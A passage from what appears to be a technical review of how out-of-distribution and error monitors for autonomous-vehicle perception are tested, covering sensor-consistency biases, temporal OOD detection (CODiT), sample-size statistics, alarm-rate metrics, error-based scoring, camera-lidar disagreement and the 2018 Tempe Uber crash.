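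Density methods have had mixed results. The normalizing flow was one of the two best monitors for objects inserted into KITTI, but a density model did far worse than softmax confidence on the void objects of nuScenes. The cause is unclear because the detectors and datasets differ. The features may suit one task better than the other, or the inserted objects may be easier to recognise for some reason other than being unfamiliar.

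### Detecting the alteration

Huang and colleagues inserted their objects without a shadow, the gap that a real object leaves in the lidar points behind it. They defend this on the grounds that the detector had already trained on objects pasted in the same way. That training makes the missing gap less unusual for the detector, but the real cars in the test still have gaps, so a monitor that uses the detector's features could tell them apart from the inserted objects.

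Echo strength is another possible clue. Huang and colleagues adjusted it to match KITTI's overall distribution, but left realistic values for each object to future work. *Detecting What Matters* considers this source of bias serious enough to prefer a fully simulated dataset.

To see how much these clues matter, the tester can insert familiar cars into the point clouds by the same procedure as the unfamiliar objects. If a monitor separates inserted unknowns from untouched cars with an AUROC of 0.90, and inserted cars from untouched cars with 0.85, it is mostly detecting the insertion. The fair test is how well the monitor separates inserted unknowns from inserted cars. The same control works for images if the generative model also paints in ordinary cars.

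The existing KITTI results provide only weak evidence. The normalizing flow's AUROC ranged from 85.4% to 93.6% across the four sources of inserted objects, and it did worse than softmax confidence on two of them. None of the inserted objects had a gap, so if the flow had mainly detected missing gaps, it should have done about equally well on all four sources. Missing gaps therefore can't fully explain the scores, but they could still have raised all four.

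### Keeping the sensors consistent

With two sensors, an alteration also has to be physically consistent across both. An object added only to the point cloud does not appear in the camera image. A monitor that compares the sensors could flag this mismatch without identifying the object, and would then fail on a real object that appears in both.

Fog is a subtler case. In a simple model, the share of light that travels a distance d through fog is t = exp(−βd), where β measures the density of the fog. A pixel with original colour J then becomes:

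I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

Here A is the colour of the fog. Laser light travels to the object and back, so its echo weakens by a factor of exp(−2βd). With β = 0.03 per metre, a visibility of roughly 100 m, an object at 50 m keeps 22% of its contrast in the image. Its lidar echo keeps 5% of its strength, if the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light. Droplets in real fog can also return false echoes.

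Adding fog to the camera image but not to the lidar data creates a mismatch that never occurs on a road. A monitor might detect this mismatch easily, and a perception model that relies on lidar would seem more robust to fog than it is.

A simulator keeps the geometry consistent between the two sensors because both observe the same 3D scene. How realistic the weather and echoes are depends on how well its programmers modelled each sensor. Bogdoll and colleagues left radar out of AnoVox because they found CARLA's simulated radar too simple to be useful.

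### The case for simulation

Bogdoll and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulated and real data, and suggest image translation to make simulated images more realistic. Their main argument is that simulation gives control over both the training and test data, which holds even if the images are imperfect. A tester could run the same drive with and without a cow on the road, and attribute to the cow any change in the OOD score that occurs before the car reacts. On a real road, the light and traffic would change between runs.

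A simulated result is therefore good evidence of what a monitor responds to, but weaker evidence of how often it will work in traffic. Roessler's test of ZoeDepth shows how badly a network can fail when it moves from real images to simulated ones, and a monitor trained in a simulator may have similar trouble with real data.

STU could help measure the gap, because it has real recordings of similar household objects. AnoVox accepts any arrangement of cameras and lidars, so a tester could copy STU's sensor setup, place the same kinds of object on simulated roads and check whether the monitors rank in the same order as on the real recordings.

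## Sequence tests: labelling frames, counting samples and measuring delay

Most benchmarks score each frame separately, even when they supply whole sequences. But the order of the frames also carries information. A street can look familiar in every image while the motion is wrong, for example when the camera has frozen or a car has started to skid. Obstacles also come into view gradually, so a mattress on the road starts as a few pixels in the distance, and an alarm is useful only while there is still room to brake.

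A tester has to decide which frames of a clip are OOD and how much evidence hundreds of nearly identical frames provide.

### When every frame looks normal

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for unfamiliar motion. They call a window of consecutive frames a temporal OOD if it comes from outside the training distribution but would look familiar with its frames out of order, for example after shuffling. A skid fits this definition because each image shows a car on a road, and only the sequence of positions reveals the skid. Sudden braking, the only temporal anomaly in AnoVox, also fits.

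The other example is "replay", in which the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image. This fits less well, because 16 identical images look just as odd after shuffling. A program that compares successive frames could detect replay without learning anything about traffic.

CODiT scores a window of 16 frames in four steps:

1. It picks one of five transformations at random: double speed, shuffling the frames, reversing them, reversing only the second half, or no change.
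2. A network trained on ordinary driving guesses which transformation it received. The score α is the network's loss, which is high when the guess is poor.
3. The program compares α with the scores of calibration windows, which are ordinary windows that the network did not train on. The p-value is (1 + the number of calibration windows that score at least α) / (1 + the number of calibration windows).
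4. It repeats this n times (20 in the main tests) and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. The monitor raises an alarm if the result is below ε, the false-alarm rate that the developer accepts.

With t as the product of the n p-values, the combined value is:

F = t · Σ (−ln t)^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

One p-value of 0.1 is unremarkable, but five of them combine to about 0.011, which is strong evidence against an ordinary window.

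The network learns how normal scenes move, so it is worse at identifying which transformation was applied when the motion is unfamiliar. Kaur and colleagues found higher losses on skids for all five transformations. A frozen camera makes all five versions of the window identical, so even a perfect network can do no better than chance, which is an average loss of at least ln 5, or about 1.61. But a car waiting at a red light also records nearly identical frames. A replay test therefore needs stationary cars among its ID windows, or a monitor that raises an alarm at every red light will score well.

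### What the CODiT tests found

For the replay test, Kaur and colleagues took 27 drives from the CARLA simulator, picked a random moment in each and replaced every later image with the one from that moment. The skid test used real video, with 100 clips of drifting cars and 34 test clips of cars driving straight. On both datasets, CODiT outperformed a 2021 method by Feng and colleagues that uses optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames. In a separate comparison on the skid data, CODiT's AUROC rose from 84.8% with the weakest set of three transformations to 90.8% with all five.

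The method also works on time series without images. Kaur and colleagues used it to separate the stride times of healthy people from those of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Its AUROC was 86.7%, compared with 76.2% for a simpler baseline.

A third driving test used software to add gradually worsening weather or darkness to the CARLA drives. Single frames reveal such changes, so Kaur and colleagues could include two older methods that score each frame separately. They measured detection delay as the number of windows from the first OOD window to the first alarm, with a threshold that keeps 95% of ID windows:

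| Method | AUROC, fog | Delay, fog | AUROC, snow | Delay, snow | AUROC, night | Delay, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, single frames | 52.0% | 33.1 | 53.2% | – | 50.9% | 72.8 |
| Compressed features, single frames | 41.0% | 19.7 | 97.5% | 0.3 | 95.6% | 4.1 |
| Optical flow | 86.1% | 5.4 | 95.9% | 0 | 75.1% | 85.4 |
| CODiT | 99.7% | 0 | 96.7% | 0 | 98.9% | 1.4 |

A monitor that flags 5% of windows at random needs about 20 windows on average to raise its first alarm, so the 19.7-window delay in fog is no better than guessing, and three of the other delays are worse. CODiT's delay of zero is impressive, but it depends on where the tester puts the first OOD window in a drive whose fog thickens gradually.

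The results in the first row are also weaker than those in the method's own paper. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Cai and Koutsoukos, reports very few false alarms and a very short delay in simulation. The two studies used different test data, and a method often does worse when a competitor runs it, so the table is fair evidence for CODiT but weaker evidence against the older method.

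### A guarantee that needs independent windows

CODiT's main theoretical claim is that it raises a false alarm on at most a share ε of ordinary windows. The proof requires independent calibration windows, but neighbouring 16-frame windows share 15 frames. Kaur and colleagues therefore took one window from each recording. For the skids, this left only 14 calibration windows, so no p-value could be lower than 1/15, or 6.7%. A single test could therefore never raise an alarm at ε = 5%.

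With these 14 windows, the measured false-alarm rate was far below ε. When Kaur and colleagues pooled about 862 overlapping windows from 34 clips, the rate matched ε on average, but the pooled windows no longer meet the proof's conditions.

Fisher's method also assumes that the p-values are independent, which is doubtful because all n come from the same window. A slightly unusual window probably gets a low p-value under every transformation. If five p-values were always equal, a limit of 5% would flag 16% of ordinary windows. The measured rates suggest that the real dependence is much weaker.

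Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), including five of CODiT's seven authors, later took a different approach in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They argue that an OOD input does not necessarily lead to an accident. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length or mass. The resulting motion was often very unlikely under the training data, yet the controller kept the pole upright in many of these cases.

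Their monitor instead predicts a vehicle's path over the next five time steps and raises an alarm if the vehicle may come too close to an obstacle. They score it by precision, recall and "timeliness", the number of steps between the alarm and the moment the vehicle comes too close. Timeliness is closer to what a driver needs to know than detection delay, which is measured from the start of the anomaly. However, the monitor receives the exact positions of the vehicle and the obstacles, so the tests provide little evidence about failures of perception.

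The newer monitor doesn't require successive inputs to be independent. It widens its safety margin after errors. The target is a margin that is large enough in 90% of steps, but the guarantee covers the average over a run and is weak for short runs. With the published settings, the guaranteed share is 0.9 − 21/T, where T is the number of steps. This gives about 80% over 200 steps, the longest drive in one of the two tests, and 6% over 25 steps.

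### Which frames of a clip are OOD?

If an obstacle is visible in 60 frames of a 200-frame clip and the tester labels the whole clip OOD, 140 frames (70%) have the wrong label. By the contamination formula, even a perfect monitor would then have an ID-positive FPR95 of 66.5%. The share of wrong labels would be higher in Roessler's ten AnoVox test drives, where the anomaly was in view in 340 of 1,850 frames, so clip labels would be wrong for 82% of frames.

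A clip label works if the monitor also produces a single score for each clip, such as its highest frame score. The threshold must then be set on clip scores. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary frames would flag nearly every ordinary 200-frame clip if the frames were independent.

Windows complicate the labels further. If a 16-frame window slides along the clip one frame at a time, 75 windows show the obstacle in at least one frame, but only 45 show it in every frame. The tester needs a rule for labelling the other 30. Labelling each window by its newest frame makes sense for measuring delay, because the vehicle has to respond to what is in front of it now.

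Even a single frame can be hard to label when fog thickens gradually or a distant obstacle covers only a few pixels at first. A tester can define the start of the event by a measurable limit, such as visibility below 100 m or an obstacle at least ten pixels wide, and publish that limit with the results. Frames just before the limit are best left out of AUROC, since neither label fits them, but kept in the clip so that the tester can see whether an alarm came early.

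### One obstacle, two starting times

Frames recorded by two sensors at the same moment can need different labels. Suppose the camera records the obstacle in all 60 frames, but the lidar returns points from it only in the last 30. The first 30 lidar frames show an ordinary road. If the tester uses the camera's labels for both sensors, those 30 frames are labelled OOD although they are ID, and the test counts a miss whenever the lidar monitor correctly raises no alarm on them.

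This can easily happen with small objects. The beams of STU's lidar are about 62 cm apart at 100 m, so a bucket 30 cm high can sit between two of them. A camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view would still show the bucket about six pixels tall. At 50 km/h, the car takes 3.6 seconds to get from 100 m to 50 m from the bucket, or 36 lidar sweeps at ten per second. In darkness, the lidar can detect the object before the camera does, because it provides its own light.

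Nekrasov and colleagues labelled unfamiliar objects in STU's lidar data, so a camera monitor scored on these labels could get no credit for an alarm raised before the lidar recorded the object. The benchmark also scores only objects with at least five lidar points, so it would miss even more of the camera's lead time.

Separate labels for each sensor would solve this. Delay should be measured from when the lidar first records the object if the monitor uses only lidar, and from when either sensor first records it if the monitor uses both. Comparing the two times would also show whether the monitor or the sensor caused a late alarm.

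### How many samples are 9,982 frames?

STU has 9,982 frames with an average of 143 per sequence, but successive frames show nearly the same scene. If a monitor misses a chair in one sweep, it will probably miss it in the next. Treating the frames as independent therefore makes the results look more precise than they are.

Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size. Let n be the number of frames, m the number per sequence and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same sequence. The correlation concerns the result being averaged, such as whether the monitor is right. The variance of an average over n frames is (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large as it would be for independent frames, so:

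effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For STU, the result depends strongly on ρ. The last column is the 95% margin of error for a measured rate of 50%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective samples | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,982 | ±1.0 |
| 0.1 | 658 | ±3.8 |
| 0.5 | 139 | ±8.3 |
| 0.9 | 78 | ±11.1 |
| 1 | 70 | ±11.7 |

The correlation of 0.5 is assumed but plausible, and it makes the 9,982 frames equivalent to about 139 independent samples. A sequence of any length then counts as at most two samples. Recording the same drives at twice the frame rate would raise the total only from 139.0 to 139.5, while ten more sequences would add about 20.

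The formula simplifies by giving every pair of frames in a sequence the same correlation, although neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones. It also treats the sequences as independent, but STU's 51 test sequences come from only six streets, so the true figure may be lower still.

Testers can avoid guessing ρ by resampling. They draw whole sequences at random, with replacement, recalculate the score and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the scores gives the margin of error. If sequences from the same street give similar results, they can draw whole streets instead, although six streets are too few for a reliable margin.

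In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that estimates from images whether a safety condition, such as enough free space ahead, has held over the last few moments. They calibrate it by whole scenario. Their test set, from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, has 49,896 time steps but only 567 scenarios of 8.8 seconds each.

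They compare two 90% guarantees, one covering a randomly chosen time step and the other covering every step of a scenario at once. The second is much harder to meet, even though the scenarios last less than nine seconds. In 96.9% of steps, one version of the monitor could certify under the first guarantee that the space ahead had been sufficient over the past 0.4 seconds. Under the second, it could do so in only 64.1% of steps, although the condition held in all of them.

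### From flagged frames to alarms per hour

A sensor that runs at 10 Hz delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with an FPR of 5% would flag 1,800 ordinary frames an hour. That is too many separate alarms for a driver or fallback system to handle.

A common remedy is to wait for three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, this would happen by chance with probability 0.05³, or about 4.5 times an hour. But false alarms tend to persist, because the shadow or parked trailer that caused them is still in view in the next frame. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 1,800 flagged frames then form about 180 runs, of which 81% last at least three frames. The rule leaves about 146 alarms an hour, more than 30 times the figure for independent frames.

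Waiting for three flags in a row also delays the response to a real obstacle. If the monitor flags each frame that shows the obstacle with a probability of one half, independently of the other frames, the first flag takes two frames on average and the first run of three takes 14. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 19 m in those 14 frames.

Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a less rigid rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It keeps a running total S of the evidence M from each frame:

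S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_{t−1} − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Suppose δ is 2, the threshold is 12 and an ordinary frame has M = 1, so S normally stays at zero. An obstacle with M = 7 adds 5 per frame and triggers the alarm after three frames. If the monitor misses the obstacle in one frame, S drops by only 1, whereas the three-in-a-row rule would restart its count. A single false spike of M = 10 raises S from zero to 8, and S then falls back to zero without an alarm.

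Koutsoukos also describes a version that combines the p-values of the last N frames, and notes that their order does not affect the result. Such a monitor collects evidence over time, which helps it detect a faint obstacle, but it would miss a skid if each frame on its own resembled the training data.

### Measuring delay and false alarms together

Two measures express these trade-offs in units that a vehicle engineer can use:

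- Detection delay is the time from the first frame in which the anomaly counts as present to the first alarm at or after that frame.
- False alarms per hour is the number of separate alarms that start while no anomaly is present, divided by the hours of ordinary driving. A run of flagged frames counts as one alarm, and the tester has to state how long a gap ends the run.

Delay and false-alarm rate are of little use alone, because a monitor can avoid all delay by flagging constantly or avoid all false alarms by never flagging. Testers should therefore compare delays at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the average delay covers only detected anomalies, a monitor that detects just the easiest ones can appear fast. Measuring the share of all anomalies that the monitor detects in time to brake avoids this problem.

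STU scores objects from 50 m, and a car at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop. The car covers the remaining 22 m in about 1.6 seconds, so the monitor has to raise the alarm within about 16 sweeps. The 14 frames in the three-in-a-row example would use up nearly all of them.

STU has the labels for such a test, because each unfamiliar object keeps the same identity throughout its sequence. A tester could find the first sweep in which an object qualifies for scoring and count the sweeps until the monitor flags it. The published protocol does not do this. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists eight measures for STU, none of which takes time into account.

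False alarms per hour would be harder to measure, since STU has less than 17 minutes of sequences with anomalies. If a monitor raised no false alarms in 17 minutes of driving, that would show only that the rate was below about 11 an hour, with 95% confidence and assuming alarms arrive independently. Showing a rate below one false alarm per 100 hours would take about 300 hours of driving without one. These hours would not need detailed labels, but someone would have to check each alarm to see whether anything unfamiliar was on the road.

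### TRIM: does looking back help?

Earlier frames can also help a monitor detect failures that are not temporal anomalies. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this with a monitor for CenterPoint, the lidar detector used in the nuScenes OOD benchmark. The monitor predicts whether CenterPoint has missed an object, familiar or not, so the labels record the detector's errors rather than novelty.

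A frame counts as an error if CenterPoint misses at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. A road user is missed if no predicted box of the right class lies within 3 m of it. The test set has 6,019 frames from 150 nuScenes scenes, and 918 of them (15.25%) are errors.

TRIM reads the activations of CenterPoint's layers and reduces each channel to five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network processes these summaries for the current frame and the three before it. The network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the activations and summarise them.

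The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of error-free frames that the monitor flags when its threshold catches 95% of errors.

| Layers used | Frames | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two early layers | 1 | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Two early layers | 4 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| All three layers | 1 | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| All three layers | 2 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| All three layers | 4 | 0.692 | 0.827 |
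| All three layers | 8 | 0.697 | 0.774 |

Using earlier frames helps a little. With two layers, four frames improve both the AUROC and the false-alarm rate. With all three layers, four frames raise the AUROC but leave the false-alarm rate unchanged, while eight frames lower it by five points. The main result comes from the best of seven layer combinations on the test scenes, so it may slightly overstate performance.

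TRIM is far from usable on its own. At 95% recall, it flags 79% of all frames, about 872 correctly and 3,872 wrongly, so its precision is about 18%. Flagging every frame would give a precision of 15%, and the single-frame version reaches 17%. At 50% recall, TRIM's precision rises to about 27%. Yatbaz and colleagues rightly recommend it as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone alarm.

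The monitor, TRIM, may also have learned partly to detect crowded scenes, which contain more objects to miss. When low confidence was used as a warning of errors, CenterPoint's highest confidence score in each frame had an AUROC of only 0.436, worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher maximum score. Counting CenterPoint's boxes would be a simple baseline to check whether TRIM is detecting crowding.

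Yatbaz and colleagues also trained TRIM to predict errors in later frames. Using all three layers, it reached an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.668 for errors 2.5 seconds ahead. These scores don't necessarily show early warning, because a detector that misses a cyclist now will probably miss the same cyclist half a second later. A stricter test would include only frames in which the detector has not yet missed anything, and the researchers plan to study when errors begin.

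The published margins of error come from three training runs with different random seeds and do not reflect the choice of scenes. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same scene, the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 293 independent samples. The best version's AUROC was 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes, a larger difference than the gain from using earlier frames. Both versions were tested on the same scenes, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone. Resampling whole scenes would show whether the gain is likely to hold on other roads.

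nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so TRIM's four frames span 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m between two labelled frames, and an error that lasts 0.3 seconds can fall between them. A delay measured on these labels could be wrong by up to half a second, nearly a third of the 1.6 seconds available in the STU example.

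## Failure records: judging monitors by what the perception model got wrong

Yatbaz and colleagues scored TRIM by whether it predicted that CenterPoint had missed a road user, familiar or not. Most benchmarks score a monitor by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that these are the inputs the perception model gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this assumption is unreliable and that testers should score every monitor by the errors it catches.

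### The case for scoring errors

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) the correct output. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor accepts every input inside this set and rejects the rest. They call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

The scope can differ from the training distribution in two ways. A model may be right on an OOD input, so that an OOD alarm makes the vehicle stop unnecessarily. It may also be wrong on an ID input, which an OOD monitor is supposed to accept. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector that failed to learn one particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

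Errors are also easier to define than OOD inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the photographs became OOD, but anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's errors.

In the following invented example, a detector trained only in clear weather processes 10,000 road users, 1,000 of them in fog:

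| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather (ID) | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Fog (OOD) | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,250 | 750 | 10,000 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 1,000 road users in fog and nothing else, so its AUROC on an OOD benchmark is 1. But it catches only 300 of the perception model's 750 errors (40%), and 70% of its alarms are for road users that the perception model got right. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.66.

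Guérin and colleagues ran this test on real classifiers. They paired each of three sets of small photographs with nine OOD sets and used two networks, which gave 54 cases. The OOD sets contained new classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify an image. They could easily simulate the perfect OOD detector because they knew which images were OOD.

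With new classes, all of the perfect detector's alarms were correct, because a classifier can't correctly label an image whose class isn't among its labels. But the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of these cases, because the classifiers also misclassified some familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks, where many of its alarms were for images the classifier had labeled correctly.

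On a road, the share of missed errors would be much higher. If half of the inputs are novel and a classifier gets 93.7% of the familiar ones right, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. The share it catches falls below 2% when only one input in a thousand is novel, because nearly all the errors are then on familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether features fall within ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out as much when they scored the monitors on OOD detection. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. This evidence all comes from small photographs of single objects, so it supports the general argument but doesn't show how large the effect is for a vehicle.

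### What error labels can't do

An error label applies only to the model that made the error. If retraining the detector in the example fixes 250 of its 750 errors and introduces 200 new ones, 450 labels become wrong even though the total only drops to 700. For the same reason, papers that use different detectors test their monitors on different errors.

Failure records go out of date when the detector changes, but this is manageable because a tester with labelled recordings can run the new detector and compare its output with the labels again. OOD labels can also go out of date. For example, fog is no longer OOD if the new training data include it.

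Missing labels are a more serious problem. nuScenes excludes debris and animals from its official scoring, so a detector that misses a mattress makes no recorded error. TRIM's labels have the same gap because they cover only road users. An error-based test built on such labels would score a monitor as correct for raising no alarm, even as the vehicle drove towards the mattress.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the error-based definition, partly because testers then don't have to decide what is OOD. But someone still has to label the unfamiliar objects and decide what counts as an error on them. In STU, for example, a tester could count an error whenever the segmentation model labels a mattress's points as road. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend adding OOD samples to error-based tests, which few researchers do.

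Errors also differ in severity. Mistaking a van for a truck matters less than missing a pedestrian, and *Detecting What Matters* goes further and labels danger regardless of what the object is. An alarm can also be useful when the model happens to be right. If developers have never tested a detector in fog, they can't know in advance that it will get 70% of road users right, so slowing down may be sensible.

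### Three kinds of monitor on a runway

Dario and colleagues include both views in one framework with three kinds of monitor:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in its intended conditions, using position and other sensor data.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An OMS monitor looks for signs of error in the model's activations or output.

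They tested one monitor of each type on the runway detector. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits of a permitted landing approach. The other two were the image and activation monitors described earlier.

The detector learned from 6,410 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues had removed about 36% of the original training images because they fell outside the permitted approach. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error on about 20% of them, meaning that it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or drew an extra box.

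Dario and colleagues used three measures, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. With all three monitors, safety gain was 9.7%, residual hazard 10.5% and availability cost 31.1%.

The published figures also show how many errors each monitor catches for the number of images it rejects:

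| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| OMS | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be correct about 20% of the time, so the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. The detector evidently performed about as well outside the permitted approach as inside it. The OMS monitor was nearly twice as precise.

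Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The figures support this only weakly, because the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, slightly less than the 51% expected if their alarms were independent and their individual catch rates were the same.

A second experiment gives a stronger reason to combine the OMS and OOD monitors. Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the test images, at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but the OMS monitor caught only 6%, which shows that a monitor that depends on the network's activations can fail along with the network.

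The OOD monitor was too sensitive in other conditions. With the weakest noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68%. In the lightest fog, it rejected 40% of images and caught 37% of errors, which is no better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is harder to accept for a car, which may drive in light fog for hours.

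The three measures and the rule for splitting the data would also work for driving. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same part, because such images look too similar to count as separate evidence. A driving benchmark could likewise keep all data from a street in the same part.

However, the rule for errors needs changing, because each runway image contains one object, whereas a BDD-100k image averages almost 19 familiar ones. If a detector found each of 19 objects with 95% probability, only 38% of images would be free of misses. A tester would have to score individual objects, or only those near the vehicle's path, as Yatbaz and colleagues did.

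### When camera and lidar disagree

When a vehicle has both a camera and a lidar, disagreement between their detectors is another possible sign of error. If the camera detector finds a cyclist and the lidar detector doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo and recording which detectors found each of about 400,000 labelled objects.

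The table gives the results for the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation set, in per cent:

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
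| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m away | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Cao and colleagues attribute this to size, since a small object returns few lidar points but may still be clear in the image. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, where developers often assume lidar is more reliable.

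In some of the misses, the model probably detected the object but misplaced its box. A box counted only if it overlapped the labelled one by more than 30% when seen from above. The box for a cone 40 cm wide fails this test if it is off by about 22 cm, while a truck's box can be off by more than a metre and still pass.

These shares also depend on the detector. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4% instead of 13.7%, and the share of cars was 2.6% instead of 5.3%. The share was higher for pedestrians than for cars with every detector tested, so this pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

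In this study, Cao and colleagues needed annotated boxes to use disagreement as a label because they compared each detector with the correct answer. Without annotations, a tester can see that two detectors disagree but can't tell whether one has missed a real object or the other has reported one that isn't there. Disagreement is still attractive as a label because it seems to need no OOD set.

Disagreement between the camera and lidar detectors also reveals only some errors. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, and the lidar detector found 42% of those. The camera detector found only 22% of the objects the lidar detector missed. Within 10 m of the vehicle, each detector found about 70% of the objects the other missed. If a vehicle accepts an object when either detector finds it, the remaining misses are the 31.2% of objects that both overlooked, and disagreement reveals none of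 them.

The objects that both detectors miss probably include unfamiliar ones. Both detectors are trained on the same list of classes, so both may classify a mattress as background and report a clear road. The study can't test this because it must have left out nearly all of the 4,513 void objects in the nuScenes OOD benchmark. Its object count is within 16 of the benchmark's number of familiar objects. The detectors also often disagree on ordinary objects. For example, 31% of traffic cones were found by only one detector.

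Disagreement is therefore a poor substitute for OOD labels, but it could help find candidates for labelling. A company could run both detectors on unlabelled recordings and have people review the disagreements within 10 m, much as CODA used lidar clusters to narrow down a million scenes. The company would need another method to find objects that both detectors miss.

### The Tempe crash

Crash investigations document cases in which a perception model's errors had consequences. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report on the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber automated test vehicle approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph.

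The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
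| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

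Pedestrians and bicycles are not novel objects, so a monitor that detects only new classes would not be expected to raise an alarm. An ODD monitor wouldn't have helped either, since Uber allowed testing at night, in dry weather and at up to 45 mph. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have been rare in the training data, but Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The crash is best described as involving a familiar object in a less familiar setting, with faults in prediction and planning making it worse.

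The changing classifications are a possible warning sign. When the class changed for the second time, 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 80 m away. It needed about 49 m to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s². A monitor that counted class changes could therefore have raised a useful alarm, provided that the response didn't depend on a distracted operator. Whether such a monitor would be practical depends on how often classes change for harmless objects, which the NTSB report doesn't cover.

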